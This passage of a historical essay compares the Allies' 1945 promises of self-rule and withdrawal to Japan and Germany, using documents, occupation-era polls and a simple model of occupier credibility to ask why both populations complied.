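The government had allowed newspapers to print the declaration at the end of July, but censors removed the promise that soldiers could go home and the assurance that the Allies did not mean to enslave the Japanese. The government was preparing its people for a last battle and evidently thought those passages dangerous. American aircraft dropped leaflets to get round the censorship. *America at war! (1941-1945)*, an online compilation of wartime documents, includes among its papers on the surrender a request from Byrnes in August for an "extensive leaflet raid". Leaflets with the texts of the Japanese offer and the American reply fell on Tokyo before the government had told the public that it was negotiating.

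Most people learned of the surrender when Hirohito read a formal proclamation over the radio at noon on 15 August. He announced that Japan had accepted the Allies' joint declaration but didn't explain what was in it. He never used the word "surrender" and spoke in courtly language that few of his listeners used. Many were unsure whether he had ended the war or was urging them to resist an invasion, according to *Hirohito Decides Fate of His Nation*, a popular account of the broadcast.

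The rescript offered continuity. Hirohito claimed to have preserved the *kokutai*, the national polity centred on the emperor, and told his subjects that he would always be with them. He asked them to endure the unendurable, rebuild the country and keep up with the progress of the world. He did not mention that foreign soldiers were coming or promise that they would leave. In a second rescript, on 2 September, he told the people to lay down their arms and carry out the surrender terms faithfully, but again did not say how long this would last.

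After the emperor had spoken, an announcer reread the rescript and went through the diplomatic exchange and the main points of the Allied terms. Newspapers held back their editions until after the broadcast, then reported that Japan had accepted the declaration. An attentive citizen could have known about the promise in Article 12 by that evening. But it was a detail in the news of a catastrophic defeat, and the emperor had given a different reason to obey. Any estimate of how many people noticed the promise, and how many believed it, has to come from the surveys and police reports of the time.

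### A policy, not a contract

Truman announced on 14 August that Japan had fully accepted a declaration "which specifies the unconditional surrender of Japan". His wording was looser than that of the declaration, in which the Allies had demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's *armed forces* and set out terms for the country.

In the document that both sides signed aboard the battleship *Missouri* on 2 September, Japan's representatives promised to carry out the Potsdam provisions in good faith and to obey the Supreme Commander, General Douglas MacArthur. The Allies accepted the surrender but made no promises in return. MacArthur went further in his speeches that day. He called the occasion "a solemn agreement", and in a broadcast to Americans he said his own side was "committed by the Potsdam Declaration of principles" to free the Japanese people from their "condition of slavery".

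Four days later Truman approved an order that corrected any impression of a bargain. The State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur (Message No. 1)* (1945) stated that relations with Japan "do not rest on a contractual basis" but on unconditional surrender, and that MacArthur was not to entertain any Japanese questions about the scope of his authority. The United States would nevertheless give the Potsdam intentions "full effect", because they were part of a policy it had stated in good faith.

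A mundane concern prompted the order. Acheson (1945) explained in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* that MacArthur expected the Japanese to dispute their duty to hand over archives and diplomatic property. If the declaration was a contract, Japanese officials could use its wording to dispute such demands. The order removed that argument, and with it any standing to complain that an occupation had gone on too long.

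*Legal Implications of Unconditional Surrender*, a paper that the American lawyers McCarthy, Richardson and Cox circulated for an interdepartmental committee shortly before the surrender, includes a draft proclamation that claims the victors had a legal right to end "Japan's existence as an independent State". The draft also disclaims any intention of using that right and denies that the Allies were annexing Japan. On this view, Japan would remain a state because the victors had chosen to allow it.

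The legal position is open to attack. In July the Allies had called the articles "our terms" and promised not to deviate from them, but by September the same articles were being described as a "statement of intentions". The lawyers recognised in their own paper that Potsdam required a surrender "on the military level" and that Japan, unlike Germany, still had a government, but they concluded that the victors' rights in the two countries would be identical. A Japanese lawyer could reasonably have replied that his government had accepted an offer. He would have had no court to take the case to, so the objection would have made little practical difference. The instruction did settle that the Americans alone would interpret the promise.

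The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries* records that MacArthur wanted to publish the instruction, and the White House released it on 24 September. By publishing it, the United States made clear to the Japanese that they could not enforce Article 12, but also repeated to the whole world that it would honour the declaration. In the inequality for when an occupier leaves, R depended on what other governments and American voters would think of a broken public pledge, not on any claim that Japan could make.

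### From the constitution to the treaties

The Japanese elected a new parliament in April 1946, with women voting for the first time, and a new constitution took effect on 3 May 1947. It placed sovereignty in the people, reduced the emperor to a symbol of the state and renounced war. Formally, Japan now had the government that Article 12 of the Potsdam Declaration required.

It is harder to judge whether the constitution reflected the "freely expressed will" of the Japanese people. MacArthur's staff wrote the draft in about a week in February 1946, after he rejected a more cautious Japanese version. The elected parliament debated it, made some changes and passed it by a very large majority, while occupation censors stopped newspapers from revealing who had written it. By then the Japanese could freely elect their representatives, but they could not choose a different kind of constitution.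 Still, they left the text unamended for decades after they regained the power to change it, which suggests they could accept it.

In March 1947, eighteen months into the occupation, MacArthur told reporters in Tokyo that it was time to start work on a peace treaty. He considered Japan disarmed and its political reform nearly complete. Thus the official best placed to judge the Article 12 conditions thought Japan had almost met them.

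The occupation went on for another five years. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to negotiate a treaty, because the Soviet government wanted a veto and the Americans wanted to include more countries and decide by majority. American policy then turned towards building Japan up against the Soviet Union, and the military chiefs were reluctant to give up their bases there. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the bases even more valuable. The Potsdam Declaration had promised that the Allies would leave "as soon as" Japan met their conditions, but in practice they also waited until leaving suited them, for reasons the declaration did not mention.

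Japan and 48 other countries signed a peace treaty in San Francisco on 8 September 1951. In Article 5, the Allies recognised Japan "as a sovereign nation" with the right to defend itself and to join collective security arrangements ("The World and Japan" Database, 1951). Article 6 required all occupation forces to leave as soon as possible after the treaty took effect on 28 April 1952, and within 90 days at the latest, which made the deadline 27 July.

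The same article contained a large exception: in the British text (FCDO, 1952), the withdrawal clause did not prevent the "stationing or retention of foreign armed forces" in Japan under an agreement with one or more of the Allies. Japan and the United States signed such an agreement, a security treaty, on the same day as the peace treaty. It gave the Americans the right to keep land, air and sea forces "in and about Japan". The Americans expected Japan to take on more of its own defence, although six years earlier they had made their withdrawal conditional on proof that Japan could no longer fight.

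The security treaty had no end date. It would lapse only when both governments agreed that other arrangements could keep the peace in the area, so Japan could not cancel it alone. If the Japanese government asked, American troops could also help put down large riots that a foreign power had stirred up.

### How far the Allies kept Article 12

Japan had been electing its own government since 1946, before the peace treaty that *How the Treaty of San Francisco Restored Japanese Sovereignty After WWII* (Whittaker, 2026) credits with restoring self-rule. In 1952 the treaty returned most of Japan's final authority, with Okinawa the main exception. The Allies therefore kept their promise of self-rule early, and they went beyond it by building institutions that outlasted the occupation. They also ended the occupation, but later than their own conditions justified.

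The Soviet Union broke the promise in Article 9 of the Potsdam Declaration that disarmed Japanese soldiers could return home. It had endorsed the declaration when it entered the war, but then took some 600,000 captured Japanese soldiers to labour camps, where tens of thousands died. Most of the survivors did not get home until several years after the surrender.

Whether the Allies kept their promise to withdraw depends on what counts as an occupying force. At San Francisco, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, attacked the treaty for allowing foreign bases to remain. A literal reading of Article 12 of the Potsdam Declaration supports him, because the Americans were the main occupiers and many of their soldiers stayed where they were. The Americans answered that their troops were no longer an occupying force, because a sovereign Japan had invited them.

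That answer holds only if Japan invited the troops freely. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida's government had suggested in 1950 that it might offer bases in order to get a treaty sooner, and the Japanese parliament approved both treaties. But Yoshida was negotiating with the power that governed his country, and he had good reason to think that refusing the bases would prolong the occupation. Japan also had no right to withdraw its consent afterwards. It gained that right only under the revised security treaty of 1960, which let either side leave on a year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years. From 1970, Japan could send the American troops home, but it chose to keep them.

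## What the Allies promised Germany

The Allies gave Germany's leaders no surrender terms in advance, whereas Japan's leaders had theirs for nearly three weeks before they surrendered. At Casablanca in January 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. The few assurances that went with this policy were about survival. Roosevelt said he did not mean to destroy the German population. After meeting at Yalta in February 1945, he, Churchill and Stalin said much the same, and added that Germans could hope for a decent life once Nazism and militarism were gone. None of them said that Germans would govern Germany again or that the Allied armies would leave.

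### The declaration of June 1945

British troops arrested Dönitz and his caretaker ministers on 23 May, which left nobody to speak for the German state, so on 5 June the four Allied commanders signed a declaration in Berlin. In the preamble, reproduced in CVCE's *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany* (1945), the four governments took "supreme authority with respect to Germany", including every power of the German government, the high command and any state or local authority, but said they were not annexing the country.

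The Berlin Declaration's statement that the Allies were not annexing Germany is the nearest it comes to a promise, and it is narrow. In the next sentence, the four governments reserved the right to decide Germany's boundaries and status later. They could still make it a protectorate, split it into three or four small states, or keep it under permanent foreign administration. They did not mention elections or say how long the occupation would last. They would station troops wherever they chose and impose further political and economic requirements, which Germans were to carry out "unconditionally".

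The same day, the four governments also explained how they would run the country. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Statement on Control Machinery in Germany* (1945), the commanders would hold supreme authority while Germany was carrying out "the basic requirements of unconditional surrender". This wording implies that their authority would eventually end, but the Allies had set the requirements and would decide when Germany had met them.

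Germans could read the declaration, since Archivportal-D's *Declaration regarding the defeat of Germany* (1945), a German archive catalogue entry, lists a copy among that year's public posters. The commanders addressed "the people of Germany" on 30 August in CVCE's *Proclamation N° 1 from the Control Council for Germany* (1945) and told them again who held supreme authority.

### Orders for the American zone

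In April 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, drew up a directive known as JCS 1067 for the general in charge of the American zone. He was to occupy Germany not "for the purpose of liberation but as a defeated enemy nation" (*Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces*, 1945, extracts in German History in Documents and Images). He was to be "just but firm and aloof", discourage his troops from mixing with Germans, and allow no political activity without his permission. He was to do nothing to revive the economy beyond what the occupation required, but he could import enough food to prevent starvation, disease or unrest that might endanger his troops.

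The Joint Chiefs described the directive as a policy for only the first period after the defeat, and they listed among its aims an "eventual reconstruction of German political life on a democratic basis". But the United States kept it secret until October 1945, so it could not have reassured any Germans before then. Those who read it afterwards would have found one encouraging clause among many harsh ones. The directive stayed officially in force until the middle of 1947.

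American planners worried about disorder. According to *Winter*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the occupation, a mission that reported in June 1945 foresaw a barren winter and a possible need "to preserve order by shooting" in Germany. In August, Eisenhower warned the Germans of hardship in the coming months. In these documents, at least, Americans expected to keep order with food and, if necessary, rifles, and did not discuss promising self-rule for that purpose.

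### The Potsdam Agreement

Truman, Stalin and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, published their agreement on Germany on 2 August 1945, a week after the Allies issued the declaration to Japan from the same town. In the text, given in the Truman Library's *Report on the Tripartite Conference of Berlin* (1945), the three leaders denied any intention to "destroy or enslave the German people", in almost the same terms as Article 10 of the declaration to Japan. If Germans worked steadily towards a democratic and peaceful life, they could "in due course" take their place among the free peoples of the world.

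The political clauses set out the order in which Germans would regain power. The Allies would restore local self-government through elected councils as quickly as military security and the purposes of the occupation allowed, and would permit and encourage democratic parties. Once elections had worked locally, they would extend to the regions, provinces and states. This was a kind of contingent withdrawal, but it did not cover national government. The Allies wrote that there would be no central German government "for the time being", only a few central departments for matters such as finance and transport, working under the Control Council, the joint body of the four commanders.

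The Allies made Germany no promise to withdraw like the one in Article 12 of the declaration to Japan. The American delegation had come to Potsdam with modest expectations. In a briefing paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials called restoring local government the first task and hoped that new political habits would "in the long run" make a genuinely democratic government possible.

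There were still hints that Germany would regain some self-rule. The Allies called their principles a policy for the "initial control period", which suggests a later period with less control. They also said that a German government would accept the peace settlement once a government "adequate for the purpose" existed. They must therefore have expected Germany to have a national government someday, but a reader could not tell from these statements whether that would take two years or thirty.

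France made even these hints less reliable. It had not been at Potsdam, and it accepted only parts of the agreement, declining to commit itself to restoring a central German government. France then blocked the central departments, which it could do because the Control Council's decisions had to be unanimous.

In the same agreement, the United States and Britain promised to support the transfer of Königsberg and the surrounding area to the Soviet Union, and all three leaders put Silesia and other eastern districts under Polish administration until a peace conference could settle the border. Germany in effect lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory. Poland and the Soviet Union then expelled most of the Germans there who had not already fled. The Allies had kept their June promise not to annex Germany as a whole, but that promise did not protect the people of these eastern territories.

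### Elections before a national promise

The Americans moved toward self-rule in their zone faster than their statements suggested. From late August 1945 they allowed Germans to form political parties at county level. Villages and small towns held the first elections in January 1946, and larger towns and counties voted that spring. In June, voters chose assemblies to write constitutions for the three main states, and they elected state parliaments before the end of the year. The other three powers began holding local elections in their zones in September 1946.

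The Americans handed over daily administration as well. By the end of June 1946, according to the volume on Germany in the US Army's Army Historical Series, local military government detachments were much smaller and could only observe and advise German agencies. Germans who went to the town hall about a ration card that summer dealt with a German official who answered to an elected German council.

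But nobody had yet said what government, if any, there would be above the states. Some officials and experts in the United States still wanted to break Germany up or dismantle its industry, and France wanted to detach the Ruhr and the Rhineland. Elected mayors and state parliaments could have existed whether Germany was permanently split into several pieces or had its own national government.

### The Stuttgart speech

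James Byrnes, the secretary of state who had answered Japan's surrender offer, addressed this uncertainty in a speech in Stuttgart on 6 September 1946. General Lucius Clay, who ran the American zone, had urged a change of policy in a cable that July and persuaded Byrnes to speak. Clay filled the opera house with American officers, journalists and leading German officials. According to a State Department article, *In historic address, U.S. backed unified Germany, promised long-term troops* (2006), Germans could hear a live translation on the radio.

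In his *Stuttgart Speech (“Speech of Hope”)* (1946), Byrnes said that the American people "want to return the government of Germany to the German people." He said that Germans throughout the country, "under proper safeguards", should now have the main responsibility for running their own affairs. He proposed a national council of the leaders of the states in all four zones, which would act as a provisional government and draft a federal constitution. An elected convention would then revise the draft, and the German people would vote on it.

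Byrnes also promised that American forces would be part of the occupation army in Germany for as long as there was one. "We are not withdrawing," he said. "We are staying here." He thought that security forces would probably have to remain "for a long period", but that inspectors could do much of the work of keeping Germany disarmed.

The table sets the speech beside the two statements from Potsdam, using the four kinds of promise described at the start.

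| | To Japan, July 1945 | To Germany, August 1945 | To Germany, September 1946 (United States only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | No enslavement or destruction | No enslavement or destruction | Repeated |
| Self-rule | A freely chosen government | Local and state level; no national government for the time being | A national government, under safeguards |
| Withdrawal | Once Japan met the conditions | Not mentioned | Not while other armies remained |
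| Full sovereignty | Implied for the main islands | A place among free peoples "in due course" | A hope that Germans would become "free and independent" |

Byrnes could speak only for his own government. His plan required the agreement of the Soviet Union and France, and the Control Council would have to approve the draft constitution. JCS 1067 was still the official order to American troops, so sceptical Germans had reason to wonder which statement of American policy to believe. The Americans were also competing with the Soviet Union for German goodwill. Time magazine reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had made virtually the same proposals two months earlier.

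Many Germans in the western zones may nevertheless have found the promise to stay more reassuring than the promise of self-government. The State Department article explains that Byrnes was referring to the large Soviet army in the east of the country. If the Americans went home and the Soviet troops did not, a new German government might last only as long as Stalin tolerated it. In the population's inequality, the promise to stay raised S, the value of the self-rule Germans could expect, because it made that self-rule more likely to survive. It did not raise q, the chance that the occupier would leave.

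There was good reason to doubt that the Americans would stay. They had been the first to leave the Rhineland after the First World War. At Yalta, Roosevelt had told Stalin and Churchill that American troops would probably not stay in Europe much longer than two years. By the summer of 1946 the United States had cut its forces there from about three million to well under half a million. The Marshall Foundation (2026) writes that demobilisation "devastated" the units that remained. Khajenoori (2021), in *The Speech of Hope at 75*, an article for the American garrison in Stuttgart, contrasts the promise to stay with the earlier withdrawal after the First World War.

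The evidence of how Germans received the speech that day is limited. *Time* described the applause as mild. Clay recalled that when Byrnes's train made an unplanned stop in another city, hundreds of Germans surrounded him to ask for his autograph. In *75 years ago, a road map of hope for Germany*, an essay published by Ideas on Europe, the writer recalls that local people understood from the speech that their punishment would not last forever and that they would not come under Soviet rule. This is only one person's recollection, though it fits the circumstances. People in the Soviet zone learned much less because newspapers there printed only a hand-out from the Soviet news agencies, according to *Challenge to Soviet* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star.

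### Sixteen months without a clear promise

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and Byrnes spoke about sixteen months later, in September 1946. In between, the Allies disarmed the country, arrested suspected war criminals and removed many former Nazis from their jobs, and they met almost no organised resistance. Byrnes's promise cannot explain why people were quiet before he made it. Molotov's offer came fourteen months after the surrender, so it leaves most of the same period unexplained.

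The gap covers the months between surrender and disarmament, when the earlier model says a promise should have mattered most. Those months had passed before anyone offered the Germans a national government. Edelstein writes that an occupier must assure people that they will regain sovereignty "relatively soon". The Allies gave Germans no such assurance in the first year, yet he counts the occupation of western Germany as one of the few successes.

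Byrnes himself gave the best reply, that the Allies had implicitly promised self-government all along. He told his audience that the United States had never intended to deny Germans the right to manage their internal affairs once they could do so democratically. He pointed out that the Potsdam Agreement "did not provide that there should never be a central German government" and had only postponed one. The June disclaimer of annexation and the local elections of early 1946 also gave Germans reason to conclude that foreign rule was temporary.

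Byrnes read the text correctly. A power that meant to rule Germany forever would have had little reason to write "for the time being". Elections are stronger evidence than declarations that an occupier plans to leave, because they create local leaders whom it would have to push aside to keep control. They are not proof, since Britain held provincial elections in India in 1937 without setting a date for leaving.

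Byrnes also weakened his own case by saying in the same speech that millions of Germans should not have to live "in doubt as to their fate", which suggests that he did not think they had understood any implicit promise. One of the four occupiers openly opposed a central government. The implicit promise was also delayed, since the Potsdam Agreement came three months after the surrender and the first elections eight months after it. The Allies did not even disclaim annexation until four weeks after the surrender.

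The argument from 1945 can still hold despite this if it depends on what people expected rather than on what the Allies promised. Germans over thirty could remember the Rhineland occupation, which had ended ahead of schedule. Some may have assumed that the new occupation would also end early, whatever the victors said. Only evidence about German opinion in 1945 can show how common this assumption was.

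The Allies' promise that the German people would survive fits the timing best, and even a permanent conqueror could make that promise. The Allies had made it before the surrender and repeated it in August 1945.

### From the Basic Law to the 1990 treaty

The four powers never set up the national council that Byrnes proposed. By 1948 the three western powers had given up on agreement with the Soviet Union, and that July they told the leaders of the western states to call an assembly to write a constitution. The German leaders hesitated because they feared a West German state would make Germany's division permanent. They insisted on calling the document a Basic Law, to show it was provisional, and on having the state parliaments, not the voters, approve it. It took effect in May 1949. West Germans elected a parliament in August, and Konrad Adenauer became chancellor in September.

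The Western Allies had thus returned national self-rule to West Germans four years after the surrender, but the Occupation Statute, which came into force that September, limited it. The Allies kept control of foreign policy, foreign trade and disarmament, among other fields. They could block West German laws, and they could resume full authority if they thought security or democratic government required it. Like the Potsdam Agreement, the statute made further progress depend on how the Germans behaved. The Allies loosened it in 1951, when they let West Germany open a foreign ministry.

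The next step depended on rearmament. In *Reversal of Policy*, a dissertation on the arming of West Germany, Goldberg (2012) finds that between 1946 and 1950 the State Department repeatedly said it was determined to keep Germany disarmed and pledged an extended American military presence. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were planning to arm Germany against the Soviet Union, at first without the State Department's knowledge. In 1952 the Western powers signed a treaty to end the occupation, but they tied it to a plan for a European army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954. Revised treaties took effect on 5 May 1955. West Germany gained "the full authority of a sovereign State" over its internal and external affairs and joined NATO. The Americans kept their promise to stay, with more than 230,000 soldiers in Europe throughout the 1950s, according to the Marshall Foundation.

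Even then the three Western powers kept their rights over Berlin, reunification and a final peace settlement. Until 1968, when West Germany passed its own emergency laws, they also kept emergency powers to protect their troops. The four victors gave up their remaining rights through the Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany, which they signed with the two German states in Moscow in September 1990. It recognised the united country's full sovereignty, confirmed its borders, limited the size of its army and required Soviet troops to leave by the end of 1994. It came into force in March 1991, nearly 46 years after the surrender.

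The discount factor used earlier gives a rough idea of how much these outcomes would have been worth to people deciding in 1945 whether to wait. If each were worth 100 on arrival and certain to come, a national government four years away would be worth about 81, West German sovereignty ten years away about 60, and the full sovereignty of 1990 about 10. Resistance was worth 30 in the example of a population able to fight. On those figures, people would have waited for what they got in 1949 or 1955, but not for what they got in 1990, even if someone had promised it in 1945.

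## Whether the promises were believed, and whether belief caused compliance

The best evidence of whether people believed these promises comes from the American zone of Germany, where the military government began polling on 26 October 1945, about five and a half months after the surrender. *Public opinion in occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) summarises the 194 reports that its pollsters wrote over the next four years. The pollsters asked how long the occupation would last, whether the Allies would leave a united country behind and, from 1948, whether people wanted the foreign armies to go, but none of the reports is about whether Germans expected to govern themselves again.

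The pollsters picked names from the lists of ration-card holders, which covered almost everyone. Their first samples had between 331 and 466 people, but by April 1947 they were interviewing about 3,000 at a time.

Everyone the American pollsters interviewed knew that they worked for the military government. In November 1948 the pollsters tested how much this affected people's answers by sending two teams round West Berlin, one from the military government and one that claimed to come from a German institute. The answers differed significantly on a third of the questions, but never by more than about 17 percentage points. Leo Crespi, who ran the polling section, suggested allowing a margin of ten points on sensitive subjects such as American prestige. Germans may have been more guarded in 1945, when they knew less about what the Americans would tolerate.

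### How long Germans expected the occupation to last

In the first half of April 1946, pollsters interviewed 993 people in the American zone and 199 in the American sector of Berlin. In the zone, 38 per cent gave no estimate of how long the Americans would stay, and 37 per cent expected them to stay ten years or more. Only about 7 per cent thought the occupation would end within three years. Berliners were more willing to guess, and 55 per cent said ten years or more.

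These figures are evidence against the idea that Germans stayed quiet because they remembered the Rhineland and expected another short occupation. Some may have expected one in May 1945. If most did, they had changed their minds within a year, and resistance did not rise when their expectations changed.

The pollsters put the same question to 188 community leaders in November 1946, two months after Byrnes spoke in Stuttgart. Three-quarters expected the Americans to stay for at least another ten years, and a quarter expected at least twenty. The leaders had noticed the speech, which 30 per cent named as one of the two most important events since the end of the war. Only the Nuremberg trials were named more often, by 40 per cent.

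Byrnes had promised that Germany would have its own government and that American troops would stay, so someone who believed both promises could have expected an elected chancellor by 1949 and American soldiers still in the country in 1966. The estimates therefore show that few people expected the troops to leave soon, but they are weaker evidence of whether people expected self-rule.

The pollsters came closer when they asked whether the Allies would cooperate successfully "to leave behind a united Germany at the end of the occupation". In 1946 about seven in ten people said they would. Because the question presupposed that the occupation would end, the answers don't show whether anyone doubted that, but they suggest that most people expected some kind of German state to follow. By February 1949 eight in ten thought the Allies would fail. The western zones stayed quiet while hope for a united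 Germany collapsed, although by then many people could look forward to a separate West German government instead.

Few Germans closely followed the step-by-step handover of power, which could not have reassured those who hadn't noticed it. In September 1946, elected assemblies in the three main states of the American zone were writing constitutions, but only 22 per cent of the 2,987 people pollsters interviewed there knew that the assemblies were meeting. In 1949 only 39 per cent knew that a parliamentary council had drawn up a constitution for West Germany.

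### Whether they wanted the occupiers to go

In April 1946, 59 per cent of people in the American zone and 70 per cent in the American sector of Berlin said foreign occupation was not a national humiliation. That November, 76 per cent of the community leaders interviewed thought the Americans *should* stay as long as the leaders expected them to.

In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that all four powers withdraw from Germany. In August, 39 per cent of people in the American zone wanted this and 49 per cent distrusted the idea. By November opposition had grown to 57 per cent, and 65 per cent thought Germany would not be politically secure if the occupiers left. Most of these people feared civil war and chaos, and some feared a Soviet attack. About half the people in West Berlin and Bremen had liked the proposal in August, perhaps because it would also have removed the Soviet army.

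A third of the zone's adults, several million people, still supported withdrawal in November. That was far more than a resistance movement needs, but almost none of them took up arms. They may have thought that fighting was hopeless, or that the foreign troops were a nuisance not worth dying over.

Some Germans also saw little advantage in having Germans in charge. In November 1948 pollsters asked about a plan to spread war losses more evenly across the population. Of those who knew about it, 40 per cent wanted the Americans to carry it out and 26 per cent preferred German authorities. Nearly all of those who chose the Americans said the Americans would be fairer. On this issue, self-rule was worth less to them, so a promise of it gave them less reason to wait patiently, and its absence would have given them less reason to fight.

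### What the Japanese expected

No comparable series of polls exists for the first years of the occupation of Japan. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's study of wartime morale, comes closest. Investigators questioned a cross-section of civilians in the months after the surrender but left out Hokkaido, Shikoku and remote parts of Kyushu.

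The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that four things sustained Japanese morale late in the war: faith in the country's spiritual strength, obedience to the emperor, a lack of news about how the war was going, and fear of what would follow defeat. People who feared defeat either did not believe the Allies' assurances or had not heard them, because censors had cut some of them.

The study is more reliable for broad patterns than for exact numbers. From their sample, the investigators estimated about 900,000 deaths from bombing, nearly three times the 330,000 in corrected figures from Japanese official sources. The people interviewed were also describing their wartime feelings to employees of the country that had just defeated them, so some probably softened their answers.

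Many Japanese were still afraid after the emperor announced the surrender. John Dower's history of the occupation, *Embracing Defeat* (1999), describes widespread alarm that the arriving soldiers would rape Japanese women. The Japanese government was worried enough to organise brothels for the soldiers within days. Most people nevertheless obeyed the order to receive the Americans peacefully, before they knew how the occupiers would behave.

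They found the occupation mostly better than they had feared, though American soldiers did commit rapes and robberies, and the occupation's censors kept many such crimes out of the newspapers. Germans seem to have had a similar experience. Merritt and Merritt suggest that many had believed Nazi propaganda about the Morgenthau Plan, an American proposal to strip Germany of its industry and break it up, and so found the actual occupation tolerable. In both countries, people could see from the first weeks that the occupiers were keeping the promise of survival, but at first they had no such evidence for the promise to hand back the country later.

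### Why an American withdrawal was plausible

Even people who had never read an Allied declaration had reasons to think the Americans would eventually go home. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million in mid-1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. In Germany, according to the Army Historical Series, the troops who had fought the war went home and another army replaced them. In September 1945 MacArthur announced that within six months he would need no more than 200,000 men in Japan, less than half the initial force.

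Much of the pressure to bring American troops home came from voters and soldiers. When the War Department slowed discharges in January 1946, thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila, Frankfurt and other cities, and families sent baby shoes to members of Congress, demanding the fathers' return. These protests were some evidence that the United States did not plan a permanent empire, since a government with such a plan would have had trouble staging them and little reason to try.

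The occupations were also expensive. American taxpayers paid for food shipments to both occupied countries. Britain, which had to spend scarce dollars on feeding its zone of Germany, began rationing bread at home in July 1946, which it had not done during the war. Neither the United States nor Britain sent settlers or wanted German farmland, and Germans could see the contrast with the expulsions further east.

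These are signs that V, the gain from staying, was low and that the occupier's citizens would punish it for staying too long. They were better evidence than a declaration because they did not depend on American honesty.

But a small garrison is ambiguous evidence. Britain ruled India for generations with a force that was tiny relative to the population, because most Indians were not fighting it. Demobilisation was partly a result of the quiet, since the Americans could not have discharged soldiers so quickly if Germans or Japanese had resisted in the autumn of 1945. The polls suggest that demobilisation had a limited effect on expectations. Most of the American army in Europe had left by April 1946, yet Germans who were willing to guess still mostly expected the occupation to last ten years or more. A shrinking American army was also little comfort to people who feared the Soviet army.

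### Other explanations for the quiet

If the promise kept people from resisting, resistance should have been highest before they believed it and risen again when they began to doubt it. The other explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Quiet from the first day, whatever the victors promise, then more resistance as people recover | Quiet from the first day, but no revolt after recovery |
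| Relief supplies | Unrest when rations fall, even if the promise is unchanged | Large food protests in Tokyo in 1946 and the Ruhr in 1947 |
| The emperor's orders | Far less resistance in Japan than in Germany | Very little in either |
| Fear of the Soviet Union | More resistance in the Soviet zone than in the western ones, and warmer feelings towards the Western powers as tension grows | Little armed resistance in any zone in 1945; warmer feelings in the west by 1948 |
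| No outside sponsor for rebels | Armed groups only where a neighbouring state supplies them | No neighbour offered help, so neither country tests this |

Exhaustion is a good explanation for compliance in the first year of occupation. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that more than 8.5 million Japanese fled their cities, about a quarter of the urban population. It describes people who had lost confidence in their leaders and in one another but were too absorbed in finding a way out of their own troubles to organise a revolt. They were no better able to organise against the Americans. But exhaustion cannot explain why West Germans remained quiet in the 1950s, when most were well fed and busy.

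Food seems to have affected opinion more than political promises did. In November 1945, 70 per cent of people in the American zone of Germany said the Americans had helped reconstruction more than hindered it. The figure had fallen to 44 per cent by September 1946, the month of the Stuttgart speech, and was about the same the following August. By August 1948 it had risen to 63 per cent. A currency reform had put goods back in the shops two months earlier, and the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, was under way.

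Hunger also led to mass protests after the Americans had promised self-rule. About a quarter of a million people gathered outside the imperial palace in Tokyo in May 1946, and several hundred thousand Ruhr miners stopped work for a day in April 1947. Both protests were peaceful or nearly so, and the protesters demanded food from the authorities rather than an end to the occupation.

Fear of the Soviet Union became important later than the other causes. Edelstein argues that "unusual geopolitical circumstances" were the key to success in Germany and Japan, and that people who cite the two cases usually underrate the Soviet threat. But he measures success mainly by whether an occupation secured the occupier's long-term interests. A shared enemy helps explain why West Germany and Japan became American allies, but it explains much less about the summer of 1945. The Soviet Union was then also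 an occupier, and Germans in its zone put up little armed resistance although it was the power they feared most.

### Whether the quiet came before the promise

In Germany, compliance came more than a year before the promise of restored self-rule. The Nazi leadership had prepared a guerrilla force, the Werewolves, who in March 1945 murdered the mayor the Americans had appointed in Aachen. Dönitz told them to stop in early May, and only scattered attacks followed.

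The polls make it harder to argue that Germans complied because they had guessed that self-rule would return. They may well have guessed that foreign rule would end some day, but that alone would not have made waiting the better choice for people who could fight. By the earlier calculation, a population able to fight accepts a ten-year wait only if it puts the chance of then getting self-rule above one half, and a twenty-year wait only if it puts the chance above 84 per cent. Germans who expected a long occupation would have needed a good deal of confidence in the Allies to prefer waiting if fighting had been a serious option, but Germany had no army left, its cities were in ruins and foreign troops held every district. Most Germans were in the position of the crushed population in the earlier table, which complies whatever it believes.

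In Japan the promise came first, but most people could not have heard the full terms until the day of the emperor's broadcast. Timing alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the promise from that of his order.

When Japan surrendered, more than three million Japanese soldiers were still overseas, many of them in armies that had not lost a major battle. To make sure that they obeyed, Hirohito sent members of the imperial family to headquarters in China, Manchuria and South-East Asia to deliver his order in person. Officials who knew these soldiers well evidently thought that they would respond to the throne. The soldiers did lay down their arms, and the Allied promise to let them go home must have made that easier for many of them, though that promise did not concern self-rule.

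### When American policy in Japan changed

American policy in Japan changed direction from 1947. In its first eighteen months the occupation had freed political prisoners, legalised trade unions and begun to break up the large business combines. Then, on 31 January 1947, MacArthur banned a general strike planned for the next day. In 1948 the Japanese government, at his direction, took away public employees' right to strike. Washington now wanted a stable Japan that could support itself and resist communism, and it dropped much of the plan to break up the combines. In 1949 and 1950 employers and officials dismissed more than 20,000 people as suspected communists, while many men whom the Americans had barred from public life for their part in the war began to return.

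Dower writes that this reversal disillusioned many Japanese, especially those on the left who had believed what the Americans said about democracy. If hopes raised by the occupier had been holding back resistance, that resistance should have appeared after 1947.

Opposition did grow, mostly through strikes, demonstrations and votes. The Communist Party won about a tenth of the vote and 35 seats in the parliamentary election of January 1949. Under pressure from Moscow, it then turned to armed struggle, with petrol bombs in the cities and small bands of would-be guerrillas in mountain villages. The villagers gave them almost no help. The party lost all its seats at the next election, in October 1952.

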